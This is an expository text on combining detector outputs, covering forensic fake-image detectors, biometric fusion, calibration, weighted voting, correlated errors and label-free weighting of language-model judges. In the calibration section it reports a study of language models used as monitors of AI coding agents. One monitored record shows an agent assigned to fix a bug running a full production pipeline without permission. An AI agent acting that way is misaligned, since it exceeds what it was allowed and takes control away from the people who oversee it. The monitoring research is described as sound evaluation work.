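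Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested "at least k" rules for detecting synthetic images in court evidence, where a false alarm can be much worse than a miss. Ali points to Scots criminal law, which requires a second independent source for crucial facts. Three openly available detectors classified 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generator, collected from X, and 2,000 older photographs from Flickr.

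| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A alone | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| Detector B alone | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Detector C alone | 7.5% | 0.05% |
| At least one | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three | 6.5% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed most of the false alarms. However, 33 photographs were still flagged by at least two detectors, compared with about 19 expected from the individual rates if the errors were independent. Requiring all the detectors to agree was useless here because detector C flagged almost nothing. Its scores did separate generated images from photographs, but at a threshold far below the usual one, so voting on verdicts discarded this information.

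Ali left the comparison with a single detector at a stricter threshold to future work, so we don't know whether the "at least two" rule beats detector B adjusted to the same 1.7%.

A smaller test on 400 of the images added a commercial detector from Hive and a check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that OpenAI had begun to put in its images. The "at least two of five" rule had a recall of 91.5% and a false-positive rate of 2%, while Hive alone had a recall of 84% and no false alarms on 200 photographs. The rule was more accurate overall, at 94.8% against 92%, but half of the test images were fakes. If only 1% were fakes, about 32% of the rule's alarms would be correct. Hive's result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.83%, and even at that rate about 32% of its alarms would be correct. Hive alone may well be the better choice where fakes are rare.

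### Adding a weak test to a strong one

More information can't hurt a decision-maker who uses it properly, but a fixed rule may misuse it. Daugman made this argument in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* about identity tests such as fingerprints and voice, which Daugman's *Biometric decision landscapes* (2000) also covers. Such a test can accept an impostor (equivalent to a detector's false alarm) or reject the genuine person (equivalent to a miss). A test's crossover point is the threshold at which the two error rates are equal.

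Suppose two independent tests are both set to the crossover point, where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. The weak test makes each kind of error at a rate of 1 in 100, and the strong test at 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the weak test makes 2,000 errors and the strong test makes 200. If the system accepts anyone who passes either test, it makes 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject. If it requires both, it makes 1 false accept and 1,099 false rejects. Either way it makes 1,100 errors, 5.5 times as many as the strong test alone. Compared with the strong test, each rule removes about 100 errors of one kind but adds about 1,000 of the other.

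Daugman's remedy is to move the weak test's threshold. For the "any" rule, he requires the weak test's false-accept rate to be less than twice the strong test's crossover rate, but his own formulas put the limit at roughly the crossover rate itself, which is 1 in 1,000 here. At 1.5 in 1,000, the combination would already make about 250 false accepts, more than the strong test's 200 errors of both kinds. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the weak test's false-accept rate to 1 in 10,000 but makes it reject 18% of genuine users. The "any" rule then makes 110 false accepts and 18 false rejects, a total of 128 errors, which is fewer than the strong test makes alone.

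Combining two equally strong tests is easier. In Daugman's example, iris recognition with both eyes, an impostor would have to match twice. The system can therefore relax the criterion for each eye, allowing up to 38% of the bits in the iris code to disagree, and reject fewer genuine users.

The count of 1,100 errors also depends on having as many impostors as genuine users. Suppose the two tests are detectors and 1% of 200,000 images are fakes. The strong detector alone makes 198 false alarms and 2 misses, again 200 errors. Requiring both detectors to call an image fake gives 2 false alarms and 22 misses, or 24 errors. But the strong detector can achieve most of this improvement alone. If the scores follow bell curves as before, it makes about 31 errors with the best threshold for these images.

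### Averaging and multiplying scores

Some rules for combining scores are equivalent to votes. If all members use the same threshold, the maximum score is above it exactly when at least one member flags the input, and the minimum is above it exactly when all of them do. With an odd number of members, the median is above it exactly when a majority flags the input. The maximum rule therefore gives a false alarm whenever any member does. In tests by Singh and colleagues, it was 72% accurate, compared with 95% for the best single detector. The mean and the product are not equivalent to votes because they also depend on how far each score is from the threshold.

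Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, worked out when multiplying and averaging are justified. They assume that each classifier measures something different about the input and returns the probability of each class given its own measurement. If the measurements are independent within each class, the correct way to combine the probabilities is to multiply them. For R detectors and a yes-or-no question, the result is

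combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × odds_R) / (prior odds)^(R − 1),

where the prior odds reflect how common true cases are. Each detector's probability already includes the prior, so multiplying counts it R times, and the division removes the extra R − 1.

If half of all items are true cases and three detectors each return 0.8, each detector gives odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.8. If the detectors provide independent evidence, the product is right and the mean is too low. If all three have picked up the same artifact, their scores reflect only one piece of evidence, and 0.8 is right.

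The sum rule, which is the same as taking the mean when priors are equal, requires another assumption. Kittler and colleagues write each probability as the prior multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ measures how much the classifier's evidence changes the prior. If every δ is small, products of several δs are negligible, and the product turns into a sum. But a small δ means that each classifier's evidence adds very little information about the input. Kittler and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in most applications.

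They then tested the rules on two tasks. One was to verify a person's identity from a frontal view of the face, a profile view and the voice. The other was to read handwritten digits from US mail with four different classifiers. The equal error rate in the table is the crossover rate from Daugman's argument, and lower is better.

| Rule | Identity: equal error rate | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
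| Best single classifier | 1.4% | 94.8% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 98.1% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.2% |
| Majority vote | not reported | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.9% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.7% |

The sum rule, which rests on the least realistic assumptions, did best on the identity task and practically tied for best on digits. The product rule was less accurate on digits than any of the four classifiers alone. One reason is that a single probability of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other classifiers output. In several of the paper's examples, one classifier gave the correct digit a probability of 0 while another gave it 1.

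Kittler and colleagues attribute the difference to how the rules handle errors in the probabilities. Under the product rule, an error's effect depends on its size relative to the probability, so a small error in a small probability can have a large effect. If a detector returns 0.01 when the correct value is 0.05, the product falls to a fifth of what it should be, while the mean of three scores falls by only 0.013. The sum rule's theoretical flaw does less harm than the product rule's sensitivity to bad estimates. Keeping scores away from 0 and 1, as some TrojAI teams did for other reasons, would limit that sensitivity.

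Daugman's argument covers only the combination of verdicts, so it does not apply to the identity results, which came from averaging scores. The voice test had an error rate of 1.4% and the two face tests were much weaker, at 8.5% and 12.2%, yet averaging all three halved the error. An average of scores lets a very confident voice match outweigh a doubtful face match. The halving is weak evidence, though, because the test set had only 37 genuine attempts, and one wrongly rejected person is 2.7% of them.

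The digit test is larger, with 2,213 images. The sum rule misclassified 43 of them. All four classifiers were wrong on 13 of those, and at least one was right on the other 30. The team could not check whether the classifiers' measurements were independent on this task.

Averaging is not always the best choice. In *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998), the product worked best for combining linear classifiers, and the median worked best for combining classifiers that label an item by its nearest neighbours in the training data.

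With only two detectors, averaging the scores and multiplying them often lead to the same decision. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proved that for two classes and two classifiers, arithmetic and geometric means are equivalent as combination rules. With scores a and b and equal priors, the mean is above 0.5 when a + b > 1. The product rule flags the item when ab > (1 − a)(1 − b), which simplifies to the same condition. The choice still matters to a user who needs very few false alarms, because the two rules can disagree at stricter thresholds. An item with scores of 0.99 and 0.5 has a lower mean than one with two scores of 0.8, but its probability under the product rule is higher, at 0.99 against 0.94.

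### Fabricated images in circulation

*WildAIGC-Bench*, published in October 2026, is a hard test of the "any" rule. A team from Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many to support false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The team used language models to search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for candidates, and human reviewers checked the evidence for each image, such as a creator's admission or the original photograph. No image detector was used to select the images, so the collection isn't biased towards fakes that detectors already catch.

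The team tested 24 detectors in three families. Ten were visual detectors trained to classify images. Six were forensic specialists, multimodal language models (which accept images as well as text) adapted to spot fakes. Eight were general-purpose multimodal models, such as Gemini and GPT, that received only an instruction to judge the image. The last column of the table shows how many fakes every detector in a family would miss if their errors were independent, calculated from their individual miss rates.

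| Family | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate | Fakes missed by the whole family | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 94 | 23 |
| 6 forensic specialists | 38.7% | 17.8% | 76 | 26 |
| 8 general-purpose models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 89 | 1.5 |

The visual detectors did far worse than on earlier tests. PE-518, which the team trained, was the best of them on eight other benchmarks, with a balanced accuracy of 95%, but it scored 60.6% here. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of photographs that the detector correctly accepts, so 50% is chance.

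At least 18 of the 24 detectors labelled 222 of the fakes (37%) as "real". For 96 fakes (16%), at least three quarters of the detectors in every family did so. All 24 detectors missed 8 images, compared with about 2 expected if the three families were independent of each other but still had the same shared misses within each family. The general-purpose models are individually the most accurate and have by far the greatest excess of shared misses. This fits the finding of Kim and colleagues that more accurate language models agree more often when they are wrong.

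Small edits were particularly hard for the detectors. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No detector both flagged the edit and accepted the original. On 17 of the benchmark's 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both pictures.

Still, the families catch some of each other's misses. Of the 94 fakes that no visual detector caught, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 and Kimi K3 caught 32. One likely reason is that general-purpose models can use knowledge about the world. Kimi flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation included the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 accepted the picture because the light and terrain looked plausible.

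The team measured how much the "any" rule gains from this by forming every pair of detectors from different families and flagging an image if either detector did. The table gives the median changes in percentage points. A pair counts as improved if its balanced accuracy was higher than that of the member in the second column.

| Pair | Compared with | Recall | False-positive rate | Pairs that improved |
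|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual and general-purpose | General-purpose member | +9.4 | +9.0 | 35 of 80 |
| Specialist and general-purpose | General-purpose member | +11.8 | +11.5 | 24 of 48 |
| Visual and specialist | Specialist member | +14.7 | +7.7 | 44 of 60 |

Adding a detector to a general-purpose model was about as likely to hurt as to help, because the typical gain in recall was barely larger than the rise in false alarms. Pairs of a visual detector and a specialist appear to do better, but they are compared with the specialist alone, which is not always the stronger member. B-Free, the best visual detector, has a higher balanced accuracy than five of the six specialists, so a pair that contains it can improve on its specialist and still be worse than B-Free alone.

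Daugman's condition helps explain which pairs work. Gemini wrongly flagged 10 of the 638 photographs, and B-Free wrongly flagged 20, which is few for a visual detector. B-Free caught 36% of all the fakes and 33% of those that Gemini missed (79 of 240), so the two miss fakes almost independently. Together they catch 73% of the fakes, against 60% for Gemini alone, and wrongly flag at most 30 photographs, which raises balanced accuracy from 79.2% to at least 84.2%. FakeVLM, by contrast, wrongly flagged half of the photographs, so an "any" rule that includes it has a false-positive rate of at least 50%, however many more fakes it catches.

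The team didn't compare the pairs with single detectors at the same false-positive rate. That would have been hard for the general-purpose models, which returned only a verdict, not a score with a threshold to lower. Adding another detector is one of the few ways to increase recall with such a model by accepting more false alarms.

The pair may also need different versions of the same image. For 126 of the fakes, the team had both the full social media post and a crop of its picture. Cropping raised mean recall by about 5 points for the visual detectors and the specialists, but lowered it by 13 points for the general-purpose models, which had been using captions and visible watermarks. The pair results come from the cropped versions, so they may understate what a general-purpose model adds when given the whole post. They may also overstate what it would add on a new fake, since some models'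 training data could have included these images and the articles debunking them.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to fakes and photographs. If only 1% of images were fake, about 28% of Gemini's alarms would be correct, compared with 14% to 19% for Gemini and B-Free together, depending on how many of their false alarms coincide. A newsroom that checks images it already suspects might accept the additional false alarms to catch more fakes, but a platform that scans every upload probably would not.

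## Putting scores on one scale and weighting them

A majority vote gives a poor detector as much weight as a good one. A plain average does too, and it also assumes that equal scores from different detectors are equally strong evidence. A team with labelled examples can correct both faults by converting each detector's scores into probabilities and then giving more weight to the detectors that provide more information.

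### Calibrating each member

Language models used as monitors can apply the same scale very differently. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models read records of AI coding agents at work and scored the failure in each from 1 to 10. In one record, an agent had saved a website token in a settings file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public. The reference score, which came from a longer process involving several models, was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, GPT-5.4 gave it 5 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 8. An average of such scores depends heavily on which models are in the ensemble.

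Suppose two detectors of fake images, A and B, both return 0.7 for a picture. Labelled examples might show that 91% of the pictures A scores at 0.7 are fakes, but only 36% of those B scores at 0.7. The average of the two scores, 0.7, is then a poor guide to whether the picture is fake. Calibration replaces each score with the share of true cases among items with that score, here 0.91 for A and 0.36 for B. A team rarely has many labelled examples with exactly the same score, so calibration methods fit a curve to all the labelled examples.

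Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. If the detector's score s is already between 0 and 1, it helps to start from its log-odds, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) does. The calibrated probability is then

1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

The team picks the a and b that give the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples that it did not use to train the detector. Changing b shifts all the scores up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.91. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, it becomes 0.36. Yang and colleagues' correction for new image generators uses the same formula with a fixed at 1.

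Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled examples by score and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose eight pictures, from lowest to highest score, are genuine, genuine, fake, genuine, genuine, fake, fake and fake. The third is out of order, so the method pools it with the two genuine pictures that follow and gives all three a 1/3 probability of being fake. The two lowest pictures get 0 and the three highest get 1.

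Isotonic regression can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which is risky when the detector is wrong. If a new fake scores very low and gets a probability of 0, the cross-entropy loss is infinite, and a combiner that multiplies probabilities will output 0 regardless of the other detectors' scores. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured how often confident predictions were wrong on 15 data sets. By its criterion, 6 of the data sets were risky before calibration, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

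Platt scaling never returns exactly 0 or 1. It keeps the order of the scores as long as a is positive, so it leaves a detector's AUC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties between items that the detector had ranked, and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that its flexibility may lead to overfitting when the calibration set is small. But it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, while Platt scaling can correct only those that fit its curve.

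The distortion depends partly on the type of model. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that methods that wrongly treat their inputs as independent push probabilities towards 0 and 1. Random forests tend to push them away from those extremes because they average many decision trees, according to the guide to the software library scikit-learn. Averaging the members of an ensemble can have the same effect, so the fused score may need to be calibrated again.

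Calibration corrects a detector's scores only on average. GPT-5.5 gave a 7 both to the harmless website token and to a record with a reference score of 8, in which an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline without permission. Any rescaling turns both 7s into the same number, so telling the two records apart requires another detector or a better one.

Once the scores are calibrated, a combiner can convert them to log-odds and add them. If half of all items are true cases and the detectors' errors are independent, A's score of 0.91 and B's score of 0.36 become log-odds of 2.27 and −0.58, which sum to 1.69, or a probability of 84%. This is the logarithmic form of Kittler and colleagues' product rule. When true cases are rarer, the sum needs a correction for the prior odds, and the method works only if every detector was calibrated for the same share of true cases.

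### The best weights for independent votes

Some detectors return only a verdict, so there is no score to calibrate. Suppose that detector i is right with probability pᵢ on true cases and negatives alike, that half of all items are true cases, and that errors are independent. An alarm from detector i then multiplies the odds of a true case by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and the absence of an alarm divides them by the same number. In logarithms, this becomes

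log-odds of a true case = v₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + vₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)),

where vᵢ is +1 if detector i flags the item and −1 if it doesn't. An ensemble makes the fewest errors by flagging the item whenever this sum is positive. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote, and each detector's weight is the log-odds that it is right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, derived these weights for groups of people.

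An accuracy of 50% gives a weight of 0, 70% gives 0.85, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60. A detector that is wrong more than half the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its votes. Each weight depends only on that detector's own accuracy, so it can stay the same when other detectors are added or removed.

Consider three detectors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. A plain majority vote has an accuracy of 0.868, which is worse than the best detector alone. In a weighted vote, the two weaker detectors have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the best detector's 2.20, so the vote always follows the best detector and has an accuracy of 0.9. If the best detector's accuracy is below about 0.845, the other two can outvote it together, and the weighted vote becomes the same as a plain majority. At 0.8, for example, its weight is 1.39 and the vote has an accuracy of 0.826, which is better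 than any single detector.

Larger ensembles allow more voting rules between following one member and taking a plain majority. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, two members have accuracies of 0.9 and three have 0.6. The best member alone has an accuracy of 0.900 and a plain majority 0.877, but the weighted vote reaches 0.927. It follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the three weak members when the strong ones disagree. The verdicts depend only on which groups of members can outvote the rest, so many other sets of weights would give the same verdicts, and a weighted vote can tolerate some error in its weights.

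With two detectors, the weighted vote follows the better one, according to *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025). Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved a related result for sensors such as radars. If two sensors have the same recall and false-positive rate and err independently, no rule for combining their verdicts has a higher recall than one sensor alone at the same false-positive rate. Three or more sensors can do better. In one of the paper's examples, four sensors each have a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Flagging whatever at least two sensors flag gives a recall of 99.95% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

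Even so, reducing scores to verdicts loses information. If the readings of those four sensors follow bell curves, adding the raw readings gives a recall of 99.98% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Weighted voting is therefore mainly useful for members that do not return scores.

### Different weights for alarms and silence

Accuracy combines missed cases and false positives in proportions that depend on how common true cases are. Suppose a precise detector has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a sensitive detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30%. On a test set in which half the items are true cases, the precise detector is 74.5% accurate and the sensitive one 82.5%. If only 1% of items are true cases, their accuracies are 98.5% and 70.3%. Weights based on accuracy would therefore favour the sensitive detector in the first setting and the precise one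 in the second.

The remedy is to weight alarms and silence separately. For a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f, an alarm adds ln(r/f) to the log-odds of a true case, and silence adds ln((1 − r)/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful detector. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives this rule for independent sensors. If a detector has the same accuracy p on both classes, the two weights are ln(p/(1 − p)) and its negative, so the rule reduces to the weighted vote above.

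If 1% of items are true cases, the log-odds that an item is one start at −4.60. An alarm from the precise detector adds 3.91, and no alarm subtracts 0.68. For the sensitive detector, an alarm adds 1.15 and no alarm subtracts 2.64. So the precise detector is informative mainly when it raises an alarm, and the sensitive one mainly when it doesn't. The table shows the results for 100,000 items if the detectors' errors are independent.

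| Precise detector | Sensitive detector | True cases | Negatives | Probability of a true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 475 | 297 | 61.5% |
| Alarm | Silence | 25 | 693 | 3.5% |
| Silence | Alarm | 475 | 29,403 | 1.6% |
| Silence | Silence | 25 | 68,607 | 0.04% |

An item is more likely than not to be a true case only when both detectors raise an alarm. Flagging only those items gives 822 errors (525 misses and 297 false alarms). The precise detector alone would make 1,490 errors, more than the 1,000 from never flagging anything. If the combiner used weights based on the accuracies from the balanced test set, it would estimate the probability of a true case after two alarms at about 12%. It would also rank an alarm from only the sensitive detector above an alarm from only the precise one, even though the precise detector's alarm is stronger evidence.

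A miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, so minimizing the number of errors is not always the right goal. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the items with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest recall at any given false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed outputs for a true case divided by their probability for a negative. The four rows of the table have ratios of 158, 3.6, 1.6 and 0.04. A user who can accept a false-positive rate of 0.3% should flag only the first row, which gives a recall of 47.5%. Adding the second row raises the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 50%, and adding the third raises them to 30.7% and 97.5%. This ranking does not depend on how common true cases are, so a team can choose a threshold this way without knowing their share.

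### Correlated scores

All these weights assume independent errors. When two detectors make the same errors, adding their log-odds counts one piece of evidence twice. The standard remedy for scores comes from economic forecasting. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out how to average two forecasts so that the error of the average has the smallest variance. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the general formula for unbiased forecasts:

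w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, 1 is a column of ones, and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to one over that forecast's error variance. For two forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c, the first one's weight is

w₁ = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

Detectors are meant to separate two classes rather than predict a quantity. If the scores in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d, where d lists each detector's average score for positives minus its average score for negatives. When these differences are all equal, this gives the same weights as the forecasting formula.

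Suppose three detectors each have an error variance of 1. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C's errors are independent of both. The formula gives A and B a weight of 0.26 each and C a weight of 0.49, so A and B together get about as much weight as C. Equal weights would give them two-thirds of the total. If A and B were exact copies, Σ would have no inverse, and any split of half the weight between them would be equally good.

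Several of Apollo Research's monitors make similar errors. The correlation between errors was as high as 0.78 for some Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Apollo averaged the monitors' scores with equal weights, and its best pairs and trios all combined models from different developers. The best trio's scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference scores, compared with 0.90 for the best single model. This comparison slightly overstates the gain, because Apollo chose the trio using the same data. Averaging several runs of the same model barely helped for most models, because it reduces random variation but not the model's bias.

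The formula can also give a good detector a negative weight. Suppose heavy compression raises detector B's score by exactly twice as much as detector A's, and neither makes any other error. Weights of 2 for A and −1 for B then cancel the error. In a less extreme case, the error variances might be 1 for A and 4 for B, with a correlation of 0.8. The weights are then 1.33 and −0.33, and the combined score has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for A alone. According to Claeskens and colleagues, one weight in a pair like this turns negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here.

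A negative weight means that a higher score from B makes the ensemble less suspicious, even though B alone is better than chance. This helps only while the two detectors share the same error. If the correlation disappears on new data, the variance with these weights rises from 0.8 to 2.2, which is far worse than A alone and worse than the 1.25 from equal weights. Restricting weights to zero or above protects against this failure but reduces accuracy somewhat on the original data.

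Correlated votes are harder to handle than correlated scores. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 80% of the time. A unanimous vote must therefore be wrong, but no weighted vote can take this into account. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to such cases, but the extended rule requires the correlations within every pair, trio and larger group of detectors. For ten detectors, that means estimating 1,023 numbers for each class. Shapley and Grofman suggest a simpler approximation, which divides the voters into blocs whose members are correlated, finds a good rule for each bloc, and then weights each bloc as if it were one voter.

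### Why equal weights often do better

Estimated weights often do worse on new data than equal weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after finding that the best ways to combine economic forecasts often made little or no use of past performance. The formula for the best weights is correct, but it requires variances and covariances that can only be estimated.

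If w* is the best weight for the first of two forecasts, using another weight w adds (w − w*)² × D to the variance of their weighted average, where D is the variance of the difference between the forecasts. Equal weights therefore add (0.5 − w*)² × D. An estimated weight that is right on average and independent of the forecasts adds its own variance times D. Equal weights are better whenever the best weight is closer to 0.5 than the typical error of the estimate. If the best weight is 0.6 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, using the estimate adds four times as much variance as using equal weights.

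Claeskens and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two forecasts, using 30 past observations to estimate the weights. The table shows the combined forecast's error variance in three of their cases (lower is better).

| Accuracy of the two forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring covariance | Estimated with covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| One has 1.3 times the error variance | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
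| One has 2.3 times the error variance | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

Estimating weights is worthwhile when one forecast is clearly better. In the first two cases, ignoring the covariance was at least as good as estimating it, as Smith and Wallis had earlier advised. Estimation gets harder with more forecasts because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of forecasts. Ten detectors, for example, have 10 variances and 45 covariances.

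Vote weights are just as sensitive. Three independent detectors, each with an accuracy of 0.7, have an accuracy of 0.784 by majority vote. If each is tested on 20 labelled items, and one happens to get 17 right while the others get 14, the estimated weights are 1.73 for the lucky detector and 0.85 for each of the others. The lucky one then outvotes the other two together, and the ensemble's accuracy falls to 0.7. A detector with an accuracy of 0.7 gets at least 17 out of 20 right about 11% of the time.

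A detector that gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study a safer weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It cannot exceed 0.5, and in this example it gives the lucky detector 0.35 and the others 0.2 each, so the majority still decides. However, it can't take full advantage of a detector that really is far better than the rest.

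Other explanations of the puzzle are compatible with this one. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Graham Elliott showed that even the true best weights often improve on equal weights by too little to make up for the error in estimating them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the best weights can change over time. The best weights for detectors could likewise change when new generators appear. A reasonable policy is to start with equal weights on calibrated scores and depart from them only when labelled data show a large, stable difference between detectors.

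### Weighting without labels

Sometimes there are no labels at all. Agreement between detectors can still reveal how accurate they are, if their errors are independent. Suppose that detectors i and j are equally accurate on true cases and negatives, and let aᵢⱼ be the share of items on which they agree. Then

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three detectors give three of these equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. For the first detector, (2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1). Detectors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 would agree on 66%, 66% and 58% of items, and the formula then gives 0.9 for the first detector. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that most detectors are better than chance.

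Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a more general method, which estimates a separate error rate for each class. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority verdict, and calculates every member's recall and false-positive rate as if these labels were correct. It then uses those rates to weight the votes and produce new, probabilistic labels, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a simpler variant for sensor networks, in which the label used to assess each detector is the combined verdict of all the others.

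The spectral method of Parisi and colleagues (2014) computes detector weights without iteration. If the detectors' errors are independent, the covariance between two detectors' votes is proportional to the product of their margins, where a detector's margin is how far its balanced accuracy exceeds 50%. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the direction in which the votes vary most, has entries approximately proportional to these margins, so the combiner can use them as weights.

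In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) compared these methods on 100 random panels of five language-model judges, which graded summaries, chatbot replies and translations. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings, first with 50 items and then with the whole data set. None of the methods used the human ratings to set its weights.

| Method | Summaries: 50 / 1,600 items | Replies: 50 / 360 | Translations: 50 / 19,725 |
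|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Spectral | 0.534 / 0.556 | 0.717 / 0.708 | 0.446 / 0.435 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

Dawid and Skene's method was worse than the plain mean with 50 items and better with the full data on all three tasks, as the combination puzzle would suggest. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 numbers per judge. AGORA, Ahn's own method, estimates only 5, because it uses the fact that a 4 lies between a 3 and a 5. Four are the cut-offs on a common quality scale where the judge moves from one rating to the next, and the fifth measures how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality. AGORA therefore calibrates and weights the judges at the same time.

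Ahn tested these parts separately. On the full set of summaries, the cut-offs alone raised the correlation from 0.543 to 0.551, and the weights raised it to 0.564. On chatbot replies, the cut-offs made no difference and the weights raised the correlation from 0.703 to 0.718. AGORA also uses links between related qualities, such as coherence and relevance, which account for the rest of its advantage. Weighting matters more when judges differ more in reliability. In Ahn's analysis, halving the spread in reliability roughly quadruples the number of items that AGORA needs to beat the mean. The gains are modest, and dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved much of the improvement on summaries.

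All the methods in the table assume that judges err independently, and they can go badly wrong when this is false. Suppose that, of the earlier detectors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker ones are copies of each other. They agree on every item, and each still agrees with the best detector on 66% of items. The formula then estimates the accuracy of the copies at 100% and that of the best detector at 66%. A combiner using these estimates would ignore the best detector, because the copies' shared errors raise their estimated accuracy.

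Some recent methods try to model the dependence between detectors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Each judge has a tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a coupling, which is positive if they tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. If the couplings are the same for positive and negative cases, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the couplings. If the couplings differ, the rule also needs a weight for each pair of yes votes.

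A combiner that ignores dependence between judges can be wrong even if it knows each judge's error rates exactly. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, two of which normally vote together. For one pattern of votes in which those two disagree, a combiner that has the correct error rates but assumes independence calculates a 97% probability of a true case. The pattern is actually about 25 times more common among negatives than among true cases, and the correct probability is 4%.

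The next tests used real tasks and six judges, including two Claude models and two Llama models. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The methods learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items. The table gives their accuracy.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
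| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same couplings for both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Different couplings for each class | 90% | 79% | 68% |

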